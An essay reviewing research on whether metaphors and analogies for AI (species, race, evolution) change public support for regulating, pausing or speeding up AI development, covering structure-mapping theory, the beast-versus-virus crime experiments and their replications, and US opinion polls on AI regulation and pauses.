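# Do analogies and metaphors change public support for regulating, pausing or speeding up AI?

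## What would it mean for an analogy to change someone's mind about AI policy?

Analogies and metaphors for artificial intelligence (AI) compare it to something more familiar, such as an animal species or an arms race. Politicians, executives, journalists and campaigners use them to explain what AI systems are and to argue over what governments should do about them. In a democracy, public support has some bearing on whether a government regulates AI development, slows it, pauses it, bans parts of it or speeds it up. Researchers can test whether a comparison changes that support by giving different people different descriptions of AI and asking everyone the same questions. Few have done this with the comparisons most common in the debate, so much of what people believe about their effects is still inference.

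An imaginary company has trained a model that writes most of the company's software and does part of the research for the next model. Four people describe this model differently, although the model and its risks are the same in each description. The first calls it a product of evolution, because companies compete, the most capable systems survive, and nobody steers the process. This seems to imply that people should adapt, or else change the pressures that determine which systems survive. The second calls it the first of a new species, more intelligent than ours, which makes restraint or a pause look like ordinary caution. The third sees a rival to humanity and will want laws that keep people in charge. The fourth sees the American entry in a race with China and will want more investment and fewer rules.

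A metaphor describes one thing in the words of another, as in "AI is a new species". An analogy explicitly compares a known case (the source) with a less known one (the target), and carries relations from the first to the second in order to draw a conclusion. Framing is broader than either. It means describing an issue so that some considerations stand out, which a writer can do without any comparison, for instance by discussing AI only in connection with jobs. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas deliberately treats metaphors and analogies together as "communicated framings", descriptions that refer to another phenomenon and assume that it resembles AI in ways that matter for how to respond to AI. He groups them because cognitive science suggests that people process the two in similar ways. The distinction is still useful in experiments, because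 an analogy supplies an argument that readers of a bare metaphor have to construct themselves.

### How an analogy carries a conclusion

The standard account of how people do this comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she works through the comparison "heat is like water", which a teacher might use to explain why a warm house cools in winter.

The listener begins by pairing objects: water with heat, a vessel with the house, the vessel's lid with the roof. Next the listener discards attributes, meaning properties of a single object. Water is wet, but nobody concludes that heat is wet. What the listener tries to keep are relations, which hold between two or more things. Suppose the listener knows two facts about vessels. One is that a vessel holds water and has a lid on top. The other is that water flows out of a vessel if someone punctures it. Both would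 fit a house, but only the puncture contains a cause, which Gentner calls a higher-order relation because it connects other relations. In a notation close to hers, the listener starts with

CAUSE { PUNCTURE(vessel) and CONTAIN(vessel, water), FLOW-FROM(water, vessel) }

and substitutes the paired objects to get

CAUSE { PUNCTURE(house) and CONTAIN(house, heat), FLOW-FROM(heat, house) }.

If a house that holds heat has a gap in it, the heat will escape. The listener may never have thought of this before, and it implies that the gap should be sealed.

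Gentner calls the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. Her other example compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass, because mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit (if the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it) and temperature is not. Gentner (2025) reports that researchers generally agree that people align relations in this way and favour connected systems of them.

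So pointing out surface differences is a weak reply to an analogy about AI. Gentner and Smith (2012) note that a dishwasher and a clothes dryer look alike but work differently, and things can also work alike without looking alike. The fact that AI systems have no bodies does little to weaken a comparison with a new species, unless having a body is one of the causes that lead one species to displace another. A critic has to show which causal step doesn't hold for AI. Even an analogy that maps neatly onto AI can lead to a false conclusion. Gentner rejected the idea that analogies select for appropriate content, because they can convey inappropriate content too.

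Metaphors are less predictable. Gentner thinks that many, perhaps most, are compressed analogies, but some convey only a single trait, as "she's a giraffe" conveys that someone is tall. One reader may take "AI is a new species" to mean only that AI is strange and somehow alive, while another may compare AI's arrival to cleverer animals pushing others aside. Participants in an experiment who read the same metaphor may therefore be responding to different arguments.

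### How comparisons reach policy

Public opinion is only one of the routes from a comparison to a law. Maas distinguishes five stages at which metaphors shape technology policy.

1. **Innovation.** Some scholars argue that calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested in the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its electric model.
2. **The study of impacts.** The likeness between software code and legal text encouraged lawyers to study what code does in society.
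3. **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by dwelling on the injuries. Similar appeals have done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. **The policymaking process.** Officials who think of AI systems as products reach for product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development.
5. **Legislation and the courts.** Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics of that description preferred an "art inspector" who measures pictures and keeps no copies, which would favour the companies on copyright.

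Most of this evidence consists of case histories, and Maas is often reporting what other scholars have argued. We can't test whether the history of the electric car would have been different under another name. The one experiment he cites on this point is about crime, and its metaphors changed the size of a majority without overturning it. The cases are also weak evidence about voters. A judge can adopt the collage comparison even if the public has never heard of it, so a metaphor's success in court isn't evidence that it changes public opinion, and a survey experiment that found no effect on the public wouldn't refute the legal cases.

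Maas also catalogues 55 analogies for AI with the policy concerns that each raises. The link between analogy and policy is looser in this catalogue than the four descriptions of the imaginary model suggest. Evolution appears twice. As an account of how AI works, it draws attention to unpredictable results and to systems that exploit flaws in their targets. It also appears as an account of AI as humanity's successor, where it raises the question of what people might owe the beings that follow them. The entry nearest to "species" is "animal", which raises concerns about empathy, possible rights and liability for harm. "Critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the model, raises concerns about races between states and the spread of the technology. Maas lists the question of whether to pause beside "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", a phrase that is hardly a metaphor.

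Someone who hears AI called a "new species" and concludes that its development should be paused has added premises, such as that the species would be dangerous and that a pause would help. Other listeners may add different ones. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes a similar looseness in Maas's list, where "black box" implies that nobody can understand how an AI system works, while "organism" implies that scientists can find out by studying it.

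### Which opinion has to change

"Changing someone's mind about AI" can refer to at least seven different survey answers. The questions in this table are illustrations.

| Outcome | A question that measures it | What a higher score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you about AI? | Whether the person wants the government to do anything |
| Perceived probability of catastrophe | How likely is AI to cause a disaster that kills most people? | Whether the person thinks any policy would prevent it |
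| Liking a message | How convincing do you find this statement? | Whether reading it altered any opinion |
| Support for regulation | Should companies have to pass safety tests before releasing a model? | Whether development should go more slowly |
| Support for a pause | Should companies stop training more powerful models for six months? | What should happen in the seventh month |
| Support for a ban | Should the government prohibit AI far more capable than people? | What would justify lifting the ban |
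| Support for acceleration | Should the government spend money or remove rules to speed AI up? | Whether the person wants safety rules as well |

Message ratings are the easiest of these measures to misread. People who already favour a pause will tend to find an argument for one convincing, so their high ratings show agreement rather than persuasion. Worry is also ambiguous, because a person who fears that China will build powerful AI first may be very worried and want faster AI development.

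Even among people who work on AI, being concerned about it does not determine which policies they support. In July 2026, Danny Sawyer of Google signed a public letter asking for tools to slow AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

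The policies have also changed, so a question about "a pause" means different things in different years. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute, a campaigning nonprofit, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. The letter mixes several comparisons, describing laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and asking whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace us. More than 31,000 people signed, but we can't tell from the signatures whether the race, the nonhuman minds or the plain argument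 about safety persuaded them.

In 2025 the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter used the word "moratorium" in its headline on the subject, which suggests that survey respondents could easily mistake a ban for a pause.

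The July 2026 letter that Sawyer signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was more modest. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Nolan (2026) later put their number above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly credited the long list of names to the choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". His claim that the choice of word increased support is plausible, but he had no comparison group.

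By September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined legislation, but still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals include requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.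 On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Amodei's plan drew objections from both directions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can afford such rules and small ones cannot. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown with China. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws as of 2 December.

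Amodei and Lifland both think the risks are serious and want slower development. They would take opposite sides in a survey that covered only a pause, but their answers would probably look the same if it covered only worry. An experimenter therefore has to specify the policy and how long it would last.

### Separating the comparison from the claim

People who call AI a new species may have picked up the phrase because they were already alarmed, so comparing their support for a pause with other people's can't show whether the phrase changed their minds. A survey experiment avoids this problem by having a computer randomly assign people to read different texts. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinions about AI, so any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the texts. Researchers call the average difference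 from the control group the treatment effect. Opposite changes can cancel out in this average. If support for a pause is 60% in the control group and 63% in the group that read an analogy, three people in a hundred may have changed their minds, or thirteen may have moved towards a pause and ten away from it.

Random assignment shows that a text had an effect, but not which part of the text caused it. Suppose one group reads "Companies are building AI systems" and another reads "AI is a new species that may displace us". If the second text raises support for a pause, the cause could be the metaphor or the claim that AI could displace us, which the first group never read. To separate the two, a study needs a literal control, a text that gives the same facts and argument without the metaphor, such as "AI systems may become more capable than people and take over the roles and resources that people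 now control". If the text uses an analogy, the control has to make the same argument without the familiar case.

Such a control is hard to write because "displace" can mean losing a job or dying out, depending on the context, and the literal version has to choose how strong a claim to make. The comparison can also leave out much of the metaphor's effect, if metaphors work by leading readers to a claim that the control states outright. Adding a third group that reads nothing about AI makes it possible to measure both the total effect and the part due to the metaphor. If support for a pause were 60% among people who read nothing, 66% among those who read the literal text and 67% among those who read the metaphor, a campaigner could correctly report a gain of seven points, though the metaphor would account for one of them.

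Small differences like that take very large surveys to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the share who support the policy to begin with and d is the shift to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level: if the text had no effect, chance would still produce a "significant" difference in one study out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real shift of size d four times out of five. With 60% support at the start, the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 7.84, or about 3.76. A shift of 5 points (d = 0.05) then requires about 1,500 people per group, and a shift of 3 points about 4,200. To test all four descriptions of AI against one control at the 3-point level, a researcher would need about 21,000 people.

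Smaller studies can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 500 people per group, a true 3-point shift would be statistically significant only about one time in six. The measured shift would have to exceed 6 points to be significant, so the studies that detected the effect would report at least double its real size. Detecting the one-point difference between the metaphor and the literal text in the imagined results would take about 35,000 people in each group. If a survey of a few thousand people finds no difference between a metaphor and its literal control, it rules out a large effect of the wording, but a small one is still quite possible.

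## How much do metaphors change policy opinions on other subjects?

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime, and they found effects large enough to detect with a few hundred people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year, and then wrote what Addison should do.

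Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Proposals for more police, more jails or harsher penalties counted as enforcement, while proposals to fix the economy, improve schools or look for root causes counted as social reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who had read about crime as a beast and 56% from those who had read about it as a virus. In a second experiment, with 253 adults recruited online, the two reports differed in only one word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus"), and the results were similar, at 71% and 54%.

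These results fit Gentner's account of analogy. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 28 people about a literal beast loose in a city, everyone wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. For a literal virus, everyone wanted to find the source and stop the spread. Readers of the crime report seem to have transferred the remedy from the metaphor to crime.

Three further experiments suggest that the word has to appear in the description, near its start, to have this effect. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither metaphor, and the two groups' proposals didn't differ. In the other two, people chose what they would investigate before giving advice. In the first of these, 178 people read a report that opened with the metaphor, and 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read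 "virus". The gap disappeared in the second, where a new sample read a report that ended with the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people understand what follows, such as a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems".

Only 3% of the students in the first experiment underlined the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most, and most chose the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that the metaphors produced larger differences in opinion than the 8- or 9-point gaps between Republicans and other participants and between men and women.

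The 18-point difference is larger than the effect of either metaphor alone, because both groups read a metaphor and the two pushed opinion in opposite directions. The synonym experiment gives a rough baseline for plain language, since everyone in it read only that crime was "ravaging" the city. About 64% of them proposed enforcement, some 7 points less than among beast readers in the second experiment and 10 points more than among virus readers. People weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

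People might also give a metaphorical answer only because it is the first to come to mind. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) tested this by having people choose from a list of policies. Across three experiments with 939 participants, 42% of those who read about crime as a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read about it as a virus. The gap had narrowed to 11 points, but it appeared even among people who couldn't remember the metaphor a few moments later.

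### The dispute over the crime experiments

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a control group that read no metaphor, which the original studies lacked. This group, a third of the participants, read "Crime is a problem". The researchers also suspected that other words in the report, such as "succumbed", were reinforcing the metaphor, so they replaced those words for half of the participants. They ran the experiment once in the Netherlands, with 253 people, and three times in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026.

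The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the reported counts show that an enforcement policy was the first choice of 53% of people who read the "beast" version, 55% who read the "virus" version and 56% who read the "problem" version. With about 340 people per group, the margin of error on each difference is 7 or 8 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a gap of 18 points, but a gap of 4 or 5 points is still possible.

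Opinions did change in the two experiments that asked about policy both before and after the report. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 according to how many of their two favourite policies involved enforcement. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word people had read. The simplest explanation is that a report of rapidly rising crime makes people want more policing. Being asked the same question twice may also have contributed, which the experiments can't rule out because no group answered twice without reading the report. Any effect of the metaphor was too small to detect alongside this change.

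*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reclassified one policy in reply to Steen and colleagues, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". Both teams had counted it as enforcement because raters in 2011 placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement), but new raters in 2014 placed it at 37. When it was counted as reform, people who read the beast metaphor were 4.9 points more likely to choose enforcement than people who read the virus metaphor in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, and 5.1 points more likely in a new experiment with 526 people. Under the old coding, people who read the virus metaphor appeared more likely to choose enforcement in the combined data.

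An effect is fragile if it changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer. Two things support the new coding. It is based on ratings from separate people at about the same time, and the metaphors changed which policies people chose, however those policies are classified. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of people who read the virus metaphor and 20% of those who read the beast metaphor. But it was the only policy on which the two groups reliably differed. The virus metaphor should also have made economic programmes more popular, but if anything fewer virus readers chose them (18% against 24%).

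To avoid the ambiguous item, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment in which 521 people chose between street patrols and educational reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. They reported a statistically significant result, but they tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor (54.4% did). Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, just short of the usual standard for significance. If the metaphor made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about eight times in a hundred. The best estimate is still a gap of 7 or 8 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than the gap.

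The two teams also disagree about what a literal control can show. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 248 people rate how severe each description made crime seem, on a 101-point scale. "Beast" scored 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58, so replacing a metaphor with "problem" also makes crime seem less severe. They concluded that no wording is neutral. This is a fair theoretical point, but it matters less to a campaigner, who wants to know whether the metaphor works better than the plain sentence that would otherwise go in the leaflet. "Horrific problem" may have been a better control, since it scored 81 for severity and people rated it as far less metaphorical, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not test whether it changed anyone's choice of policy.

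I would trust the later studies more. Two opposed metaphors for crime probably do lead to slightly different choices, by perhaps 5 points, and the difference between either metaphor and plain language is probably smaller.

### Wars, races and foreign conflicts

The closest precedent for talk of an AI race comes from climate change. For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) wrote three versions of a short article about American efforts to reduce carbon emissions. One called these efforts a war against climate change, another called them a race against it, and a literal version referred to the issue of climate change. The Conversation reported that 3,000 Americans took part online.

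When the problem was described as a war, people saw more urgency and risk than when it was described as a race, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour to conserve. Those who read the literal version tended to fall in between. So "race" seems to have made the problem feel slightly less pressing than no metaphor did, even though the word implies hurry.

The findings on the climate race metaphor don't transfer directly to AI, because they measure perceptions and personal intentions rather than support for a law. The metaphor also describes a different kind of race. Countries in the climate race all face the same danger and benefit from each other's progress, while in the AI race a rival country's progress is the reason to hurry.

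A stronger emotional response to a metaphor doesn't always mean a larger change of opinion. In a follow-up, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) measured Americans' feelings and climate attitudes before and after they read texts with war metaphors. According to Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America*, the metaphors raised fear in both parties, especially among Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become more willing to act.

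*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) reports three experiments that measured support for a specific policy. Participants, all American citizens or permanent residents, read an invented newspaper opinion piece arguing that the United Nations should intervene in a conflict between two fictional countries. One version used conventional metaphors (the region would be "trapped" in war), another used novel ones ("entangled") and the third was literal ("involved"). Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with sending troops.

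| Experiment | People | Conventional metaphors | Novel metaphors | Literal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 310-word article | 331 | 5.65 | 5.36 | 5.27 |
| 2: 159-word article, denser metaphors | 301 | 5.47 | 5.59 | 5.61 |
| 3: repeat of the second | 608 | 5.38 | 4.89 | 5.36 |

In the first two experiments, the differences in policy support were no larger than chance would produce. In the third and largest, novel metaphors weakened the argument they were used to make, reducing agreement by about half a point, while conventional metaphors made no difference.

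Ahrens and colleagues also looked for indirect effects, in which a metaphor changes how people see the text, which then changes how they see the policy. In the first experiment, readers rated the article with novel metaphors higher in quality than the literal one, and people who rated the article higher also agreed more with the policy. In the second and third, readers found the novel metaphors more original. People who found the text more original liked it more, and those who liked it more supported the policy more. These effects were tiny, about 0.05 points on the 7-point scale in the last two experiments.

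They are also weaker evidence than the direct comparisons. Participants were randomly assigned the metaphors they read, but liking the article wasn't randomly assigned, and people who already favoured sending troops may have liked it for that reason. In the third experiment, the indirect effect through liking also changed sign depending on the analysis. It was positive when the analysis included perceived originality and negative when it didn't, while overall agreement went down.

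None of these texts contained an explicit analogy. Historical analogies are common in foreign policy, where "another Munich" is an argument for standing up to an aggressor and "another Vietnam" is an argument for staying out. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich tested the influence of these two analogies without stating them. He gave students an imaginary crisis in which a hostile neighbour threatened a small democracy, and asked how the United States should respond. In one version, incidental details recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, they recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. Dean Rusk was secretary of state during much of that war.

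Students who read the first version recommended more forceful action, even though the name of a hall has no bearing on whether an intervention would succeed. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that people discard surface features and keep causes. A surface feature may be enough to bring a past event to mind, and the lesson people already associate with that event then shapes their recommendation. If so, an allusion to nuclear weapons could affect a reader's opinion about AI even if the reader never works through the comparison. The effect would also depend on the reader knowing the history and having drawn the expected lesson from it.

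### The average effect, and what makes it larger or smaller

Individual experiments disagree, but meta-analyses pool the results of many. Ahrens and colleagues cite three: Sopory and Dillard (2002), Van Stee (2018) and Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019). All three found that metaphors are on average slightly more persuasive than literal wording, though the advantage varies a good deal between experiments.

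Sopory and Dillard estimated the average effect as a correlation of 0.07, or a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between people who read a metaphor and people who read a literal text. If opinions follow a bell curve and 60% of people support a policy after reading the literal version, a shift of that size would raise support to about 65%. In the third foreign-policy experiment, agreement fell by about 0.36 standard deviations, so a metaphor can do far worse than average, and presumably another can do far better.

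The effect of a typical metaphor is probably smaller than five points, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published and small experiments tend to produce inflated estimates.

The evidence on **novelty** is mixed. Sopory and Dillard found the largest advantage for a single novel metaphor that came early in the text and described a familiar subject. In the foreign-policy experiments, readers recognized the novel metaphors as novel, but in the largest experiment they liked the text slightly less than the literal one. "AI is a new species" is a more striking phrase than "the AI race", but this alone doesn't make it more persuasive.

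**Familiarity with the subject** could strengthen or weaken a metaphor's effect. Steen and colleagues suggest that people may use a metaphor only when they need it to understand the topic. That would explain why metaphors had so little effect on opinions about crime, which everyone already has ideas about. It would also mean that metaphors should affect opinions about AI more, at least among people who know little about it. But Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors had a greater advantage when the subject was familiar. I don't think the existing evidence settles which is right for AI.

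**Prior opinion** seems to limit the effect, although the evidence is not fully consistent. In the 2013 crime experiments, describing crime as a beast instead of a virus raised support for enforcement by 12 points among Democrats and 13 among Independents, but lowered it by 3 among Republicans, who favoured enforcement more to begin with. Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubted that Republicans resist framing in general. They cited an earlier experiment in which Republicans were much more willing to support a carbon-reduction programme when its cost was called an offset instead of a tax, while Democrats supported it under either name. People may be harder to persuade on issues where they are already committed. But only 155 Republicans took part in the 2013 experiments, and the difference between the parties did not appear in the statistical models that best fitted the 2015 data.

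In nearly all of these studies, participants read one metaphor and no opposing message, whereas a voter may hear AI described as a race with China and as a dangerous new species on the same evening. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing political messages, though not metaphors in particular, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). They found that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

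This is also the best indication of how long a metaphor's effect might last. In the crime and foreign-policy experiments, researchers measured people's opinions within minutes of reading and did not contact them again. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that the effect could grow over time. People who had read crime described as a beast were more interested in information about police and prisons, and what they learned might reinforce their first impression. But the researchers showed only that the metaphor affected what people chose to investigate. Repetition might also strengthen the effect, since a metaphor that appears in the news every day has more chances to influence people than one sentence in a survey. But people who hear it every day are also likely to hear competing metaphors.

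### What to expect from a metaphor about AI

I estimate that one short AI metaphor, compared with a literal sentence making the same claim, would shift support for a policy by about 2 percentage points in the intended direction immediately after reading. I wouldn't be surprised by anything from a 3-point loss to a 6-point gain. I inferred this from research on other subjects, starting with the 5 points implied by the oldest meta-analysis. I lowered that figure because published averages tend to be too high, the crime experiments with a literal control found no effect, and none of the foreign-policy experiments found a direct gain.

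Two metaphors that suggest opposite policies could produce a larger difference in support than a single metaphor would, perhaps 4 or 5 points, as in the recent crime results. If the true effect of a single metaphor is 2 points and 60% of people initially support the policy, an experiment would need about 9,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

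## What does the public think before anyone supplies a comparison?

The calculations above assumed that 60% of people support a policy before they read anything about it. That is realistic for AI policy in the United States, and perhaps slightly low. Between half and three-quarters of Americans want more regulation, slower development or a pause, depending on the policy and the question. Fewer than one in ten want AI to develop faster.

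The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% thought it had done too much. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% said "too little", but so did 43% of those who expected a very positive one.

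The centre asked the question again in June and July, mostly of the same people. The share answering "too little" had risen to 68%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The share was 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans.

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. It may have risen faster before that, based on an older series. In a September 2024 YouGov poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than a year earlier.

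These levels aren't comparable, because YouGov asked about AI as one of 40 industries while the Annenberg researchers asked about the government's record. Changes within each series are better evidence, and they suggest that demand for regulation grew quickly between 2023 and 2024 and has grown slowly, if at all, during 2026.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

Most people also think AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

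Someone who says this has not yet endorsed any policy. People also seem to distinguish between slowing AI development and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it.

Questions about a pause are more specific. In April 2023 YouGov asked about the pause proposed in an open letter the month before, and the research organization Rethink Priorities later asked its own version of the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers the summer of 2025. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from two progressive lawmakers, and Common Dreams reported the result.

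| Poll | What people could support | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | The pause in the open letter, in three versions | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research, with views from both sides | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
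| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Support looks about ten points higher in the later polls, but the policies differ. The open letter proposed a pause of at least six months. Verasight's pause would last until regulations were stronger, so the question gave people a reason to agree. Data for Progress combined a pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. It also polled likely voters instead of all adults.

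A gap between the parties may have opened. Rethink Priorities found no difference by party in support for a pause in 2023, while 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill in 2026. If respondents knew who wrote the bill, that could explain some of the gap.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports similar figures. Of 2,000 adults polled in the autumn of 2025, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Only 5% wanted developers to build expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The institute had a stake in the results, having campaigned for both a pause and a ban, and participants read descriptions of the technology before answering. But Verasight had found slightly more support for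 a pause two months earlier, so the institute's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the high support.

The evidence on outright bans is older. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned national samples of about 1,200 adults in late 2021 and again in spring 2023. A further survey of about 1,100 adults followed that summer. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI capable of good and bad experiences. Opposition to building such systems had grown since 2021.

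In the same year, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so at least a few people must have wanted both the ban and the rights. People who see AI as a being with its own interests may still prefer that nobody create it.

The Future of Life Institute obtained almost the same figure in 2025, when 64% said that developers should never build superhuman AI or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. The 64% combines those two answers, but the institute published them separately for expert-level AI, where 17% said "never" and 40% said "not until it is safe". If opinion on superhuman AI divides in a similar way, support for an unconditional ban is well short of a majority. AIMS participants in 2023 may also have wanted a ban only until AI was proven safe.

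There is no good evidence that support for a ban has risen since the AIMS surveys, but people do seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in general. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. Two years later, Quinnipiac University found that 38% expected more good and 44% expected more harm, according to the Future of Life Institute. By early 2026, 17% of people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, and 42% expected a negative one. The three questions offered different answer choices, so the size of the change is uncertain.

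### Why a high starting point matters

When most people already support a policy, a message in its favour has few people left to persuade. Researchers call the resulting limit on what an experiment can find a ceiling effect. If a share *s* of people support a policy at the start, and a message wins over a share *c* of the others while putting off a share *l* of the supporters, support changes by

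c(1 − s) − l × s.

Suppose a message persuades one in ten people who don't support regulation to support it, but makes one in twenty supporters change their minds. If support starts at 40%, it rises by 4 points. If it starts at 68%, as in the summer Annenberg survey, it falls by 0.2 points, because supporters outnumber everyone else by more than two to one. A striking comparison that some supporters find silly could therefore persuade a fair number of people and still show no effect on average.

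People who still don't support more regulation may also be harder to persuade than existing supporters were. Most of them aren't hostile to regulation, though. In the summer survey, 22% thought the government had done about the right amount, while 8% thought it had done too much.

Support for regulation has more room to grow among Republicans than among Democrats, since 42% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats did not say "too little". An experiment that reports only a national average could miss the effect of a comparison that persuades only Republicans. Support for acceleration has far more room to grow, because few people think development is too slow.

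Support can still go above 70%. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is a goal rather than a law, and respondents could agree with it without giving anything up. Support might fall if a question named the product they would have to wait for or the agency they would have to fund.

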